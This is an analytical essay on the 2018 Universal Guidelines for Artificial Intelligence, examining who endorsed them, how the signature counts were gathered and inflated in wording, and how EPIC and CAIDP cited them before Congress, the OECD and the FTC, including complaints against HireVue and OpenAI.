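# Endorsements of the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence: who signed, how the signatures were used and what they show

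## What the Guidelines say and how signatures were collected

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (the Guidelines) are twelve principles for institutions that build or use AI systems. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, issued them in Brussels on 23 October 2018 and asked people and organizations to sign in support. The published list headed 2018 now includes about 330 individuals and 76 organizations. Signatories added their names but took on no duty to apply the principles.

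The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group founded in 1994, set up the coalition in 1996 to promote public participation in decisions about the future of the internet, according to The Public Voice. The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute supported it at first. EPIC now does so through its own fund, which also helps non-governmental organizations (NGOs) attend official meetings. Marc Rotenberg, then EPIC's president, led the 2018 campaign. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) recalled that they had helped develop the text with computer scientists and legal experts; Kisselburgh was EPIC's scholar in residence in 2018. Homo Digitalis (2018), a Greek digital rights group, announced on launch day that it had signed what it fairly called "EPIC's Universal Guidelines".

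### The twelve principles

Most of the principles in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) are one sentence long. In the preamble, the sponsors place the main responsibility for AI systems on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy them, and ask for the guidelines to be adopted in ethical standards, national law and international agreements. In a companion document, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), they limit the scope to systems that affect people's rights and decline to define AI, beyond assuming some degree of automated decision-making.

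Two of the twelve guidelines give rights to individuals. People have a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it, and a right to a final determination made by a person. The second right is weaker than it sounds. The sponsors conceded in the memorandum that nobody can insert a person before every move of a driverless car, and wrote that a human must assess the outcome where an automated system fails.

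Seven are obligations on institutions, public and private. An institution must:

- let the public know that it is responsible for a system
- keep unfair bias and impermissible discrimination out of its decisions
- evaluate a system before deploying it, and answer for what the system decides
- ensure that decisions are accurate, reliable and valid
- establish where its data came from, and assure their quality and relevance
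- assess and control the risks of systems that direct physical devices
- secure its systems against cyberattack

The sponsors take the duty to evaluate to mean that a project should not go ahead if an assessment reveals substantial risks. Under this reading, it is the most demanding of the duties.

Two more principles bar any institution from keeping a secret profiling system and any national government from keeping a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. The sponsors call such scoring "unitary scoring" and limited the ban to governments because they thought competition and regulation might restrain a private company's scores, while nothing would counterbalance a state's. The twelfth principle requires an institution to shut a system down if human control of it is no longer possible.

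Few people object to accuracy or cybersecurity in the abstract, so a signature is more informative about the signer's views on secret profiling, state scoring and shutdown, where people might disagree. In its comments on a Council of Europe draft recommendation on AI and human rights, EPIC (2019) found nearly all of the Guidelines' principles already there and asked the Council to add those three.

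### Draft, sign-on and launch

EPIC had run this kind of campaign before. In October 2009, *Call for Signatures* (Rodriguez, 2009) asked organizations and individual experts to sign the Madrid Privacy Declaration by e-mail ahead of a Public Voice conference, to be held alongside that year's meeting of data protection commissioners. More than 100 had signed by then, according to a note at the foot of *The Madrid Privacy Declaration* (2009), and within two weeks Gross (2009), in *The Madrid Privacy Declaration*, was urging individuals around the world to join them. The 2018 campaign followed the same order. Experts and allied groups signed first, the Guidelines were released alongside the commissioners' conference, and a wider call for signatures followed.

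The earliest known version of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a two-page draft from 9 October. It has an address for comments at the top and the placeholder "(List the signatories)" at the bottom, under a line introducing the experts and organizations in support. The sponsors had thus planned the list before they settled the text, which they changed considerably over the next two weeks.

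Several of the changes narrowed the Guidelines. The draft barred national governments from keeping "a score" on citizens, which on a literal reading would have covered a tax office's risk rating or a state examination mark. The final wording covers only a "general-purpose score". "Bias" became "unfair bias", a necessary change because the sponsors themselves held, in the memorandum, that all automated systems make decisions that reflect bias. The final text also omits a duty to make decisions replicable and a sentence confining secondary uses of data to the original purpose of collection. The latter rule, which lawyers call purpose limitation, is one of the oldest in data protection, and its removal is the change a privacy group would be most likely to notice.

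The shutdown duty also changed. The draft required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control" of it, while the final text requires termination when human control "is no longer possible". An institution therefore no longer has to act before it loses control, but only once control is gone, and arguably only once nobody else has control either. By then, it may be unable to terminate the system.

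Other edits made the text more demanding. The sponsors expanded a bare accountability clause into a duty to evaluate a system before deployment. They required safety controls where the earlier text had required only an assessment of physical risks, and they added funders to the institutions that bear responsibility.

This matters because some people may have signed after reading the draft. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) reproduces the twelve principles in their draft wording and ends by announcing that sign-on is open to individuals and organizations. A supporter who reached the form from that page would have read the wrong text. The institute was close to the campaign. Its director also headed the Boston Global Forum, which is on the list of endorsers, and Rotenberg sat on one of its committees. Near the top, the page contradicts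 its ending by describing the sign-on as still to come. Perhaps staff pasted in a circulating draft and added the last lines when the form went live.

Others signed on The Public Voice's own website. On 17 October, CSISAC, the civil society advisory council to the OECD, invited its members and anyone else to sign there in its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It is not known which wording the website showed that day, and no known record shows whether the sponsors went back to early signers with the final text. Most early signers would probably have signed either version, but an endorsement from before the launch is stronger evidence of support for the general approach than for the exact wording of, say, the scoring ban.

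A large share of the endorsements came before the launch. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* already claimed endorsements from more than 150 experts and 40 organizations. The launch press release, EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018), repeated the figures and linked to a list of endorsements as of 22 October.

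The launch was a three-hour symposium on the afternoon of 23 October at the Palais d'Egmont in Brussels, beside the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, the yearly meeting of the officials who enforce privacy law. Only people with a place at the conference could attend, according to the programme, The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018). EPIC helped fill those places by offering scholarships for NGOs, as its *Registration Opens for Public Voice Symposium on AI and Ethics* (2018) records, and more than 130 delegates from 85 NGOs registered. The keynote speaker, the law professor Anita Allen, sat on EPIC's board. She also endorsed the Guidelines from the podium of the main conference, according to EPIC's *ICDPPC 2018 Conference Highlights* (2018).

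The heads of the British, Irish and French privacy authorities also spoke on the programme's panels, along with officials from the OECD and the US Federal Trade Commission, but speaking there did not amount to endorsing the Guidelines. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, was the only regulator whose endorsement EPIC announced that day. Later accounts blur this distinction. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Public Voice* says the panelists "officially" published the Guidelines, which would make several regulators co-issuers. The commissioners also released a separate AI declaration that day, as Bloomberg Law's *Data Protection Authorities Endorse Fairness, Transparency in AI* (2018) reported, and support for that declaration should not be counted as support for the Guidelines.

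Two days after the launch, EPIC wrote that support was growing rapidly, so it was widening the call to "more experts from every discipline". Its post sets no test of expertise and ends by asking anyone who agrees to sign.

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), which EPIC submitted to the US National Science Foundation on 26 October, includes a printout of the web page used to collect signatures. The form for individuals has fields for a title, first name, last name, affiliation and web address, which signers filled in themselves. It has no box for reservations and no way to support only some of the principles, so a signature covers all twelve. Above the fields is the line "Affiliations for identification only", a standard disclaimer on open letters, which means that a professor who signs speaks for herself and not for her university.

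### The announced totals

EPIC kept a running count of signatures and repeated it in nearly everything it published about the Guidelines. Each figure below is a minimum, because EPIC wrote "more than" or "over".

| Date | Experts | Organizations | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2018 | 150 | 40 | 30 |
| 25 October 2018 | 200 | 50 | not given |
| December 2018 | 230 | 60 | not given |
| February 2019 to July 2021 | 250 | 60 | 40 |
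| November 2021 | 300 | 60 | not given |

The December figure comes from EPIC's statement to the House Armed Services Committee. The count of 250 and 60 first appears in EPIC's *Representatives Lawrence and Khana Introduce Resolution on AI Policy* (2019), and EPIC was still using it in a July 2021 notice on EPIC's *White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Signing may have almost stopped, but more likely staff were reusing a stock sentence. The November 2021 figure is less well documented than the others, but it is consistent with the current list of about 330 individuals.

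Signature counts published in the same weeks often differ. On 25 October EPIC published both the invitation, which gave 200 experts and 50 organizations, and its conference highlights, which gave the launch-day figures of 150 and 40. An issue of EPIC's newsletter soon afterwards has "more than 200 experts and 50 organizations" in one item, "nearly 50 NGOs" in another and "more than 220 experts and NGOs" in a third. *What The Universal Guidelines For AI Mean for Marketers*, published by the advertising trade outlet MediaPost, gave 170 experts and 40 NGOs.

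The counts differ because the total was rising and people copied it at different times. None of this looks like deceit, but two of the figures could mislead a careful reader because they are similar and count different things. The submission of 26 October opens with "over 250 organizations and experts", a combined total that it breaks down at the end into 200 experts and 50 NGOs. Four months later, "more than 250" referred to experts alone.

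The invitation of 25 October is imprecise in another way. EPIC wrote that more than 200 individuals and 50 organizations had signed since the public release. But 150 individuals and 40 organizations had signed before it, so the figure must be the running total, and about 60 names were added in the two days after the launch. Of the roughly 310 endorsements that EPIC claimed by February 2019, about 190 were collected before the Guidelines were officially public. The early total therefore reflects more how well EPIC and its partners could mobilize people they could already reach than how the public received the text.

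Signing seems to have stayed open for a long time after that. The Spanish company Kanteron Systems announced its support in January 2020, in *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years (2018-2023)* (2023) lists it among the 2018 organizations. The center, which Rotenberg founded and which now publishes the list, may have put a late signer under 2018, or the company may have announced an old signature late. The number of organizations grew from "more than 60" in 2021 to 76 on the list, which suggests that some were added late. The center formally reopened signing in 2023, for the fifth anniversary, and lists the individuals who signed then under a separate heading.

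## Who signed

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) lists the signers on one web page, *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023). The figures below come from counting the entries on that page, taken at face value. The page lists 76 organizations and 330 individual entries under the heading 2018. Three people appear twice, so the individual entries represent 327 people. Another 117 individuals, none of them on the earlier list, signed in 2023.

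| Region | Organizations (2018) | Individual entries (2018) | Individuals (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 150 | 29 |
| Europe | 31 | 114 | 27 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 10 | 21 | 9 |
| Asia and Middle East | 3 | 26 | 29 |
| Canada | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Africa | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Oceania | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 76 | 330 | 117 |

(Türkiye counts as Asia here, and Bermuda and Puerto Rico as Caribbean.)

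The individual signers from 2018 come from 42 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, which supports EPIC's claim of 40. But Americans and Europeans make up 80% of the entries, and about half of the countries have only one or two signers each.

### The organizations

Most of the organizations are easy to classify by name, but some fit two groups. The Center for Digital Democracy, for instance, works on both privacy and consumer protection. Each count could therefore be off by one or two.

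| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and digital rights groups | 21 | Privacy International, Panoptykon Foundation (Poland), Derechos Digitales (Chile), Homo Digitalis (Greece), KICTANet (Kenya) |
| Companies and business bodies | 17 | Kanteron Systems (Spain), Valohai (Finland), Legal Robot (United States) |
| Other advocacy groups | 10 | Public Citizen, Southern Poverty Law Center, Government Accountability Project |
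| Ethics and policy institutes | 9 | Foundation for Responsible Robotics (Netherlands), DataEthics.eu (Denmark) |
| Consumer groups | 8 | BEUC, Consumer Federation of America, Norwegian Consumer Council |
| Scientific and professional societies | 3 | American Association for the Advancement of Science, Federation of American Scientists |
| Universities and public bodies | 3 | Universidad Técnica Estatal de Quevedo (Ecuador) |
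| Unclear from the name | 5 | |

Just over half of the organizations, 39 of 76, are advocacy groups, as one would expect from a campaign that a privacy group ran through a civil society coalition. The privacy and digital rights groups are the most international part of the list, with seven from Europe, six from the United States, six from Latin America, and one each from Japan and Kenya. Five of the eight consumer groups are European and three are American. Of the ten remaining advocacy groups, nine are American and one is Chilean.

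Europe has more signatory organizations than the United States only because of its companies. Eleven of the 17 companies that signed are European and two are American. Without the companies, the United States would have 24 organizations and Europe 20.

Apart from an entry for the staffing company Adecco, the businesses are mostly small software and consulting firms. Some of them had more at stake than the advocacy groups did. A privacy group gives up nothing by endorsing a ban on secret profiling, but Valohai sells a platform for managing deep learning, so the duties of evaluation and data quality would fall on its customers and perhaps on Valohai itself.

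BEUC, a federation of consumer organizations from across Europe, counts as one endorsement, just as a one-person consultancy does. The total of 76 is therefore a poor measure of organized support, and the names are more informative.

At least 15 of the 76 organizations are also listed as the affiliation of someone who signed personally. These individuals include Ali Nouri of the Federation of American Scientists, Noel Sharkey of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics and John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog. Nothing is wrong with this, since a person may hold a view and also lead a group that holds it, but adding the two totals to get "over 400 endorsements" would count some decisions twice.

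### What AAAS's endorsement consisted of

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*, is the best-known organization to sign. In its launch release, EPIC put AAAS first among the signatories and called it "the world's largest multidisciplinary scientific society". AAAS had therefore signed by launch day, before EPIC's wider call for signatures.

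As far as anyone can document, AAAS's endorsement consists of an entry on the list. AAAS is not known to have announced the endorsement, given reasons for it or said who approved it. Much smaller signers did announce theirs, including Homo Digitalis, on launch day, and Kanteron Systems, which published a notice with the full text of the Guidelines. The evidence for AAAS comes from the sponsors. When Rotenberg (2018) wrote to the National Science Foundation about the Guidelines, he cited The Public Voice's own endorsement page in the footnote on endorsements.

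Still, the AAAS entry is very probably genuine. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman who was then chief executive of AAAS, signed as an individual without giving an affiliation. Kei Koizumi, a science policy specialist on its staff, also signed as an individual and gave AAAS as his affiliation. Holt is unlikely to have signed without noticing that AAAS was also on the list, and he had plenty of time to object. EPIC had been citing AAAS for seven months when he gave the opening remarks at an EPIC panel on AI policy on 5 June 2019. The programme, EPIC's *AI and Human Rights* (2019), billed him as the AAAS chief executive. The panel discussed the Guidelines, according to EPIC's newsletter.

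The leadership of AAAS knew about the endorsement and was comfortable with it. It is unknown whether the board voted, whether any committee examined the twelve principles, or whether the members heard about it. There is evidence that the society's leaders agreed with the document's aims, but none that its experts studied the claims in it, which would have made the endorsement evidence that the principles are technically sound.

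In July 2018, AAAS had also joined EPIC, the computing and engineering societies ACM and IEEE, and nearly 100 experts in a petition that urged the White House to seek public comment on AI policy. The petition is easy to confuse with AAAS's endorsement of the Guidelines, and EPIC's *algorithmic transparency Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes both in the same short notice. The petition took no position on secret profiling, scoring or shutdown. Of the three societies, only AAAS is on the list of endorsers.

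### The individuals

Lawyers are the largest group on the list of signers. As EPIC wrote two days after the launch, many of the individual signers were experts in "Artificial Intelligence (AI), Computer Science, Engineering and privacy".

About 40 entries list a law school, a law firm or a legal profession as the affiliation. At least 20 more are from well-known legal scholars who listed only a university. Together they make up nearly a fifth of the list and include many of the leading academics in privacy and technology law. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, then both at the University of Maryland, had written an influential article on automated scoring, which The Public Voice put on the reading list for the Brussels symposium. Mireille Hildebrandt of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel studies how automated decisions affect the rule of law. Julie Cohen, Woodrow Hartzog, Tim Wu and Jonathan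 Zittrain also signed.

The other fields are harder to count, because a university's name doesn't show a signer's field. Going by what the recognizable signers are known for, at least 30 work in computing and security and about 25 in AI research and ethics. The computing signers include Terry Winograd, who wrote one of the early programs that could follow instructions in English; Ben Shneiderman, who helped found the study of human-computer interaction; and Eugene Spafford, Peter Neumann and Bruce Schneier, who are among the most respected people in computer security.

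Those who signed as AI specialists in 2018 mostly came from established academic AI, robotics and the study of bias. James Hendler is a senior AI researcher, and Raja Chatila is a senior researcher in robotics. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, had long argued that people must stay responsible for the machines they build. Joy Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League and shown that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

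The signatories also include social scientists who study surveillance, among them Shoshana Zuboff, David Lyon, Gary Marx and Oscar Gandy. Others are public figures. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, listed the Human Rights Foundation as his affiliation, and John Podesta, who had been White House chief of staff under President Clinton, listed the Center for American Progress. The investor Roger McNamee and the writer Jaron Lanier, both prominent critics of social media companies, also signed.

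About 116 of the 330 entries have the title "Prof." and about 80 more have "Dr.", so roughly 60% of the signers claimed an academic title. The rest are company staff, practising lawyers, NGO workers, students, retired people and members of the public. Fifty-four entries list no affiliation. A few of those belong to well-known people, such as Schneier, Lanier and the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle, but most do not.

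The signatures also cluster by institution, which the national totals don't show. Eight entries list Harvard or one of its schools. Six of the fifteen from Belgium list the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and five of the six from South Korea list one government research institute, the Korea Information Society Development Institute. Colleagues presumably passed the form around. The six South Korean signatures are therefore closer to a sign of interest at one workplace than to a sample of Korean opinion.

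### Did Buttarelli sign for his office?

Giovanni Buttarelli was a serving regulator. As European Data Protection Supervisor, he oversaw how European Union institutions handled personal data and advised them on new laws. His office also hosted the commissioners' conference at which the Guidelines came out. If the office had endorsed the Guidelines, they would have had the backing of an official EU body within hours of their release.

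There is good evidence that Buttarelli personally endorsed the guidelines. EPIC announced the same day that he had endorsed them at the Public Voice event, and his name is on the list. He isn't among the speakers on The Public Voice's programme, so he may have spoken from the floor or dropped in. He died in 2019, and CAIDP still credits his "support and endorsement" in a tribute to him.

The entry reads "European Data Protection Supervisor", which could mean the post or the institution. But it is listed among the individuals, and the institution is not listed among the organizations. The sign-on form said that individuals' affiliations were for identification only. Paul Nemitz, a senior official at the European Commission, avoided this ambiguity by leaving out his affiliation.

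Buttarelli's own words point the same way. The morning after the launch, he opened the public session of the conference with a long speech, published as *Choose Humanity* (2018). He praised the commissioners for "adopting a historic document on Artificial Intelligence", meaning their own declaration, and did not mention the Guidelines. He also cited a formal opinion on digital ethics that his office had issued in 2015. The office took positions through such opinions, and none endorsing the Guidelines is known.

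He wrote about the guidelines soon afterwards on his office's website. In *What do we learn from Machine Learning?*, he described The Public Voice as "an alliance of NGOs and individuals" that had chosen the conference to launch "its own" guidelines. He wrote that the twelve principles "extend and complement" those in the commissioners' declaration, a shorter text he had just helped adopt. He wrote favorably of the guidelines but described them as somebody else's work, and he didn't mention having endorsed them.

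Buttarelli most likely supported the Guidelines personally and let the sponsors use his title, without committing his institution. His endorsement still has some value, because regulators are usually careful about what they endorse and he could have stayed off the list, as the British, Irish and French commissioners who spoke at the event did.

### The 2023 round

In the autumn of 2023, CAIDP marked the Guidelines' fifth anniversary with a conference and a new call for signatures. It invited people to "join the experts and organizations" behind what it called one of the most influential frameworks for governing AI. CAIDP reopened the 2018 declaration for signature, even though its conference announcement named sustainability and gender equity as issues that had emerged since.

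The 117 people who responded came from 41 countries, according to CAIDP's count of 17 November 2023. A recount gives the same number if Puerto Rico is counted as part of the United States. The number of countries was about the same as in 2018, though there were only roughly a third as many people. The combined American and European share fell from 80% to 48%, while Africa's rose from 2% to 12% and Asia's from 8% to 25%. Kenya and Türkiye, which had no individual signers in 2018, had six each.

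CAIDP's own network accounts for part of the change in geography. Sixteen signers gave the center as their affiliation, and eleven of them were outside the United States, in countries such as Malawi, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. CAIDP trains research fellows from many countries, and some of them evidently signed. But without those sixteen, the American and European share of the round would be almost the same, at 49%, so the change does not depend on them.

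The signers also seem to have been more junior. Only three of the 117 have the title "Prof.", against more than a third of the entries in 2018. This overstates the difference, because about 30 people gave a university, one of them described himself as a law professor without using the title, and the 2023 form may not have asked for titles as the 2018 form did. But the affiliations also suggest a more junior group, with doctoral students, independent consultants, practising lawyers and six people from youth groups such as Encode Justice and Fidutam. CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* includes biographies of nine signers as participants in the anniversary event and describes three of them as students. The clearest exception is Wonki Min, a former South Korean vice minister for science who had chaired the OECD's expert group on AI. Nobody in the 2023 round is as widely known as Kasparov or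 Schneier.

There is no list of organizations for 2023, but at least two signers said they were endorsing for one. In the messages that accompany CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI*, one person writes "on behalf of" AI & Partners, a British firm, and another on behalf of the Student Political Research Initiative for New Governance, a youth policy group. CAIDP lists both as individuals. One of the nine people whose messages it published, a self-described CAIDP "alumnus", is missing from the list of signers.

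The messages are short and warm. A Kenyan privacy manager called the Guidelines a baseline for national policy, and a German researcher who works on certifying AI systems wrote that she often draws on such declarations in her arguments. Several writers praised transparency, accountability or safety in general terms. None mentioned secret profiling, government scoring or the duty to shut a system down, the principles on which a signature would be most informative.

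Only the student group asked for a change. It declared its firm support for the Guidelines and requested "addendums" to make them "more inclusive of youth voices", but did not propose any wording.

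## How the sponsors used the endorsements

When EPIC recommended the Guidelines to officials, it nearly always added a version of the same sentence, stating that more than a certain number of experts and organizations had endorsed them, often "including the American Association for the Advancement of Science". EPIC was still using the sentence in July 2021, when it proposed the Guidelines as the basis for federal legislation, and CAIDP used it in a legal complaint in 2023.

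### The audiences

| Date | Audience | Request |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | National Science Foundation | Adopt the Guidelines in the national plan for AI research, and enforce them |
| November 2018 | A Senate committee | Put the Guidelines into US law |
| Late 2018 | OECD Global Strategy Group, Paris | Member countries should endorse the Guidelines |
| December 2018 | House Armed Services Committee | Base AI legislation on the Guidelines, and seek public input |
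| January 2019 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Participants should adopt the Guidelines |

The National Science Foundation (NSF) was collecting advice on an update to the government's 2016 research plan. In its comments, EPIC went through the plan's seven strategies and argued for the relevant principles under each, with examples such as an Amazon recruiting algorithm that was biased against women. The signatures appear only in the introduction and the conclusion. This is reasonable, since the number of signatures gives an official a reason to read on, but EPIC has to persuade the official with the rest of the document.

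EPIC's public notices about its letters to Congress are much shorter than the letters and rely more on the number of endorsers. In the notice about the Senate letter, EPIC called the Guidelines a model policy, described their aims in one line and gave the number of endorsers. The notice about the House letter follows the same pattern, so people who read only the notices had little else by which to judge the Guidelines.

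In Paris, Rotenberg spoke to senior officials from OECD countries. EPIC reported the endorsements there as coming from "across 40 countries" and did not mention AAAS, presumably because a long list of countries would impress foreign officials more than an American scientific society would. Rotenberg was asking governments to endorse the Guidelines, which would have meant far more than the existing signers' endorsements. The OECD countries instead adopted their own AI Principles in May 2019, with the support of the United States.

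The Davos appeal, *Public Voice Urges World Economic Forum to Adopt Universal Guidelines for AI* (EPIC, 2019), is the exception because it gave no count of signatures. It argued that the Guidelines would reduce bias in algorithms, promote safety in military uses of AI and rebuild trust in institutions, so the sponsors could evidently make their case without the signatures.

No known official reply to any of these appeals mentions the signatures. The government published EPIC's comments to NSF along with everyone else's, with a disclaimer that the responses do not represent its views.

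### What the count could prove

The sponsors rarely explained what a reader should conclude from the number of endorsements. The number could support at least three arguments, each of which needs different evidence.

The most natural reading of the endorsements is that competent people judged the principles sound. That requires signers who knew the relevant subject, had read the final text and had reached their own view of it. A dozen specialists who gave written reasons would be more persuasive than 300 names. For example, the guidelines include a right to know the factors, logic and techniques behind a decision. The sponsors conceded in their explanatory memorandum that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but held that an explanation must still be possible. Whether it is possible for a given kind of system is a technical question, which a machine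 learning researcher is better qualified to answer than a privacy lawyer. A signature without written reasons doesn't show whether the signer considered that question.

The sponsors also used the endorsements to argue that support for the Guidelines is broad and international. This argument depends much more on the number and variety of signers than on their expertise. The signers would have to represent many more people than themselves, or at least come from well beyond the sponsors' own circle. This is in tension with the argument from expertise, because opening the form to everyone makes the list broader but less expert. The sponsors wanted to show both breadth and expertise, and they used the same total for both.

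The most ambitious argument is that the Guidelines are already a norm, which a regulator may apply to companies that never signed. For this to be true, either somebody with authority must have accepted the principles or institutions must actually follow them. If several of the companies that signed had changed their products to comply, that would be some evidence of a practice. But signing committed them to nothing, and the sponsors offered no evidence of such changes in their filings.

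The first two arguments are enough for Congress because a legislature can enact a good idea that nobody has tried before. The FTC has to apply existing law, so the sponsors needed the third argument there.

### "Experts" and "computing societies"

Two phrases in the sponsors' later versions make the list sound more authoritative than it is.

On 25 October 2018 EPIC counted more than 200 "individuals" as signatories. The next day, in the comments to NSF, it called them "experts". EPIC had already used that word for the people who signed before the launch, when it was approaching specialists, and it kept using it after opening the form to everyone.

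By 2023 CAIDP was claiming endorsements from "more than 300 experts". Most signers do have an academic title, and many without one are clearly experts. But the 2018 list has 327 people, so the claim is true only if at most 26 of them are not experts. The list probably includes more than 26 students and little-known signers without an affiliation. "More than 300 people, most of them academics" would have been accurate and nearly as impressive.

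The other phrase comes from *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* (Kisselburgh and Rotenberg, 2021), an article about the White House's plan for such a bill. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg wrote that the endorsers included "leading scientific and computing societies". AAAS's endorsement supports the word "scientific". But ACM and IEEE, the two computing and engineering societies that most readers would think of, are not on the list, though some of their members signed as individuals.

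Kisselburgh had been the first chair of ACM's Technology Policy Council, so she was well placed to know what ACM had endorsed. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with the July 2018 petition for public comment on AI policy, which ACM and IEEE did join and which EPIC often mentioned alongside the Guidelines. The petitioners were responding to a closed White House meeting on AI and American industry that May. The sponsors had also drawn on both societies' work, listing an ACM statement on algorithms and IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* among the memorandum's references. Neither joining the petition nor being cited in the memorandum amounts to endorsing the Guidelines.

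The petition was easier for a society to support than the Guidelines, and it may have had more effect. In September 2018 NSF asked for public comments on the research plan. EPIC (2018) described the request as "following" the petition, which may mean only that the request came afterwards.

In the same article, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg called the Guidelines "widely endorsed by the AI community". But only about 25 of the recognizable signers work in AI research and ethics, a field with many thousands of researchers.

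### Signatures as public policy

The FTC enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers. Under a test Congress added to the Act in 1994 (15 U.S.C. § 45(n)), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

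The same subsection allows the Commission to consider "established public policies" along with all other evidence, but these policies "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. So even if everyone accepts a policy as established, the Commission still needs evidence of injury to win a case.

In 1964 the FTC adopted a looser test, as it recounted in a speech (FTC, 2003). It considered whether a practice offended public policy as set out in "statutes, the common law, or otherwise", and "otherwise" could have covered a declaration with 300 signatures. In its later policy statement on unfairness, the FTC made consumer injury the primary focus and added that any policy on which it relies heavily should be widely shared and come from formal sources, such as statutes and court decisions.

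Expert signatures do not meet the requirement of a formal source, because the signers could not commit the United States to anything and the individuals among them did not commit their employers. A long list of endorsers could at most help to show that a policy with an official source is widely shared.

#### HireVue, 2019

EPIC filed a complaint against HireVue in November 2019. HireVue, a Utah company, sold software that assessed job candidates from video interviews, and more than 700 employers used it. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that HireVue had failed to meet the "minimal standards" in the OECD AI Principles "or the recommended standards" in the Guidelines.

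EPIC drew the same distinction on its case page, *In re HireVue*. It called the OECD Principles "established public policies" within the meaning of § 45(n) and noted that the United States had endorsed them. It did not make that claim for the Guidelines, and instead cited their endorsement by 250 experts and 60 organizations.

Even the OECD Principles are a debatable case, because they are a non-binding recommendation that the executive branch endorsed but Congress never enacted. But a government had at least committed itself to them. Lawyers commenting on the complaint in The National Law Review described the Guidelines as "12 non-binding principles".

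The complaint didn't depend on either document. To meet the three parts of the statutory test, EPIC argued that HireVue's secret algorithms injured candidates by invading their privacy and keeping them from getting jobs, that candidates could not opt out, and that HireVue had shown no benefit to outweigh the harm. EPIC separately accused HireVue of deception for denying that it used facial recognition.

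The FTC is not known to have acted on EPIC's complaint. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis, which it said "wasn't worth the concern", but it continued to analyze candidates' speech, intonation and behavior. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the change came a year after its complaint. The complaint may well have contributed, since it added to the public criticism that HireVue acknowledged, but nothing suggests that the endorsements did.

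#### The rulemaking petition, 2020

In a January 2020 statement to a Senate committee, EPIC (2020) was less careful about the status of the Guidelines. It described the complaint as accusing HireVue of violating "baseline standards", including both the Guidelines and the OECD Principles, and no longer distinguished minimal from recommended standards.

In February EPIC petitioned the FTC to write a rule on commercial AI. On its page about the petition, it wrote that policymakers and experts had established "widely adopted legal standards" for AI. It then listed the OECD Principles, the Guidelines with their endorsement count, and the White House budget office's new guidance to federal agencies. The Guidelines were not a legal standard anywhere, regardless of how many endorsements they had.

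EPIC also wrote that the budget office's guidance "incorporates many of the precepts" of the OECD Principles and the Guidelines. If so, this was better support for the Guidelines than the signatures, because the guidance came from the government. But the overlap is in general matters such as fairness, transparency and safety, and none of the guidance's ten headings is about secret profiling, government scoring or shutting systems down.

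Asking for a rule was nevertheless a sensible strategy. In its *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*, EPIC invoked the FTC's power to define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. Breaking such a rule normally counts as breaking the FTC Act. A rule containing some of the Guidelines would have bound companies directly, regardless of who had signed them. But the FTC would first have needed reason to believe that the practices were unfair and prevalent.

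For that purpose, EPIC offered evidence of consumer harm and figures on how many businesses used AI. It also cited figures showing that majorities of the public thought automated decisions unacceptable in criminal risk assessment (56%), résumé screening (57%), job interviews (67%) and consumer scoring (68%). These figures support only particular limits on AI, but they are better evidence of public opinion than the list of signers, which does not describe the public.

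An FTC spokeswoman confirmed that the agency had received the petition and declined to comment further, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence, EPIC Petition Says* (2020). The Commission had no duty to respond to such petitions until it changed its rules in September 2021. In August 2022 it began work on a possible rule about commercial surveillance and data security, which overlapped with EPIC's request. There is no evidence that the endorsements influenced that work.

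#### OpenAI, 2023

CAIDP went furthest, asking the FTC in March 2023 to investigate OpenAI, stop further commercial releases of its GPT-4 model and require safeguards. Rotenberg, who had led EPIC when it filed the HireVue complaint, was by then CAIDP's president.

CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) declares both the OECD Principles and the Guidelines "established public policies" within the meaning of the FTC Act, in identical words and with the same citation to § 45(n). CAIDP could cite the US government's endorsement of the OECD Principles. In support of the Guidelines, it described their origin and gave the number of endorsers, by then 300 experts and 70 organizations in 40 countries.

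The Public Voice released the Guidelines at its own event alongside the 2018 meeting of the data protection commissioners, which Buttarelli hosted. CAIDP's statement that they "were set out at" the commissioners' meeting is misleading because it gives the impression of an official origin. EPIC had made the same mistake on its HireVue page but got it right on its page about the rulemaking petition, which refers to a "Public Voice meeting in Brussels".

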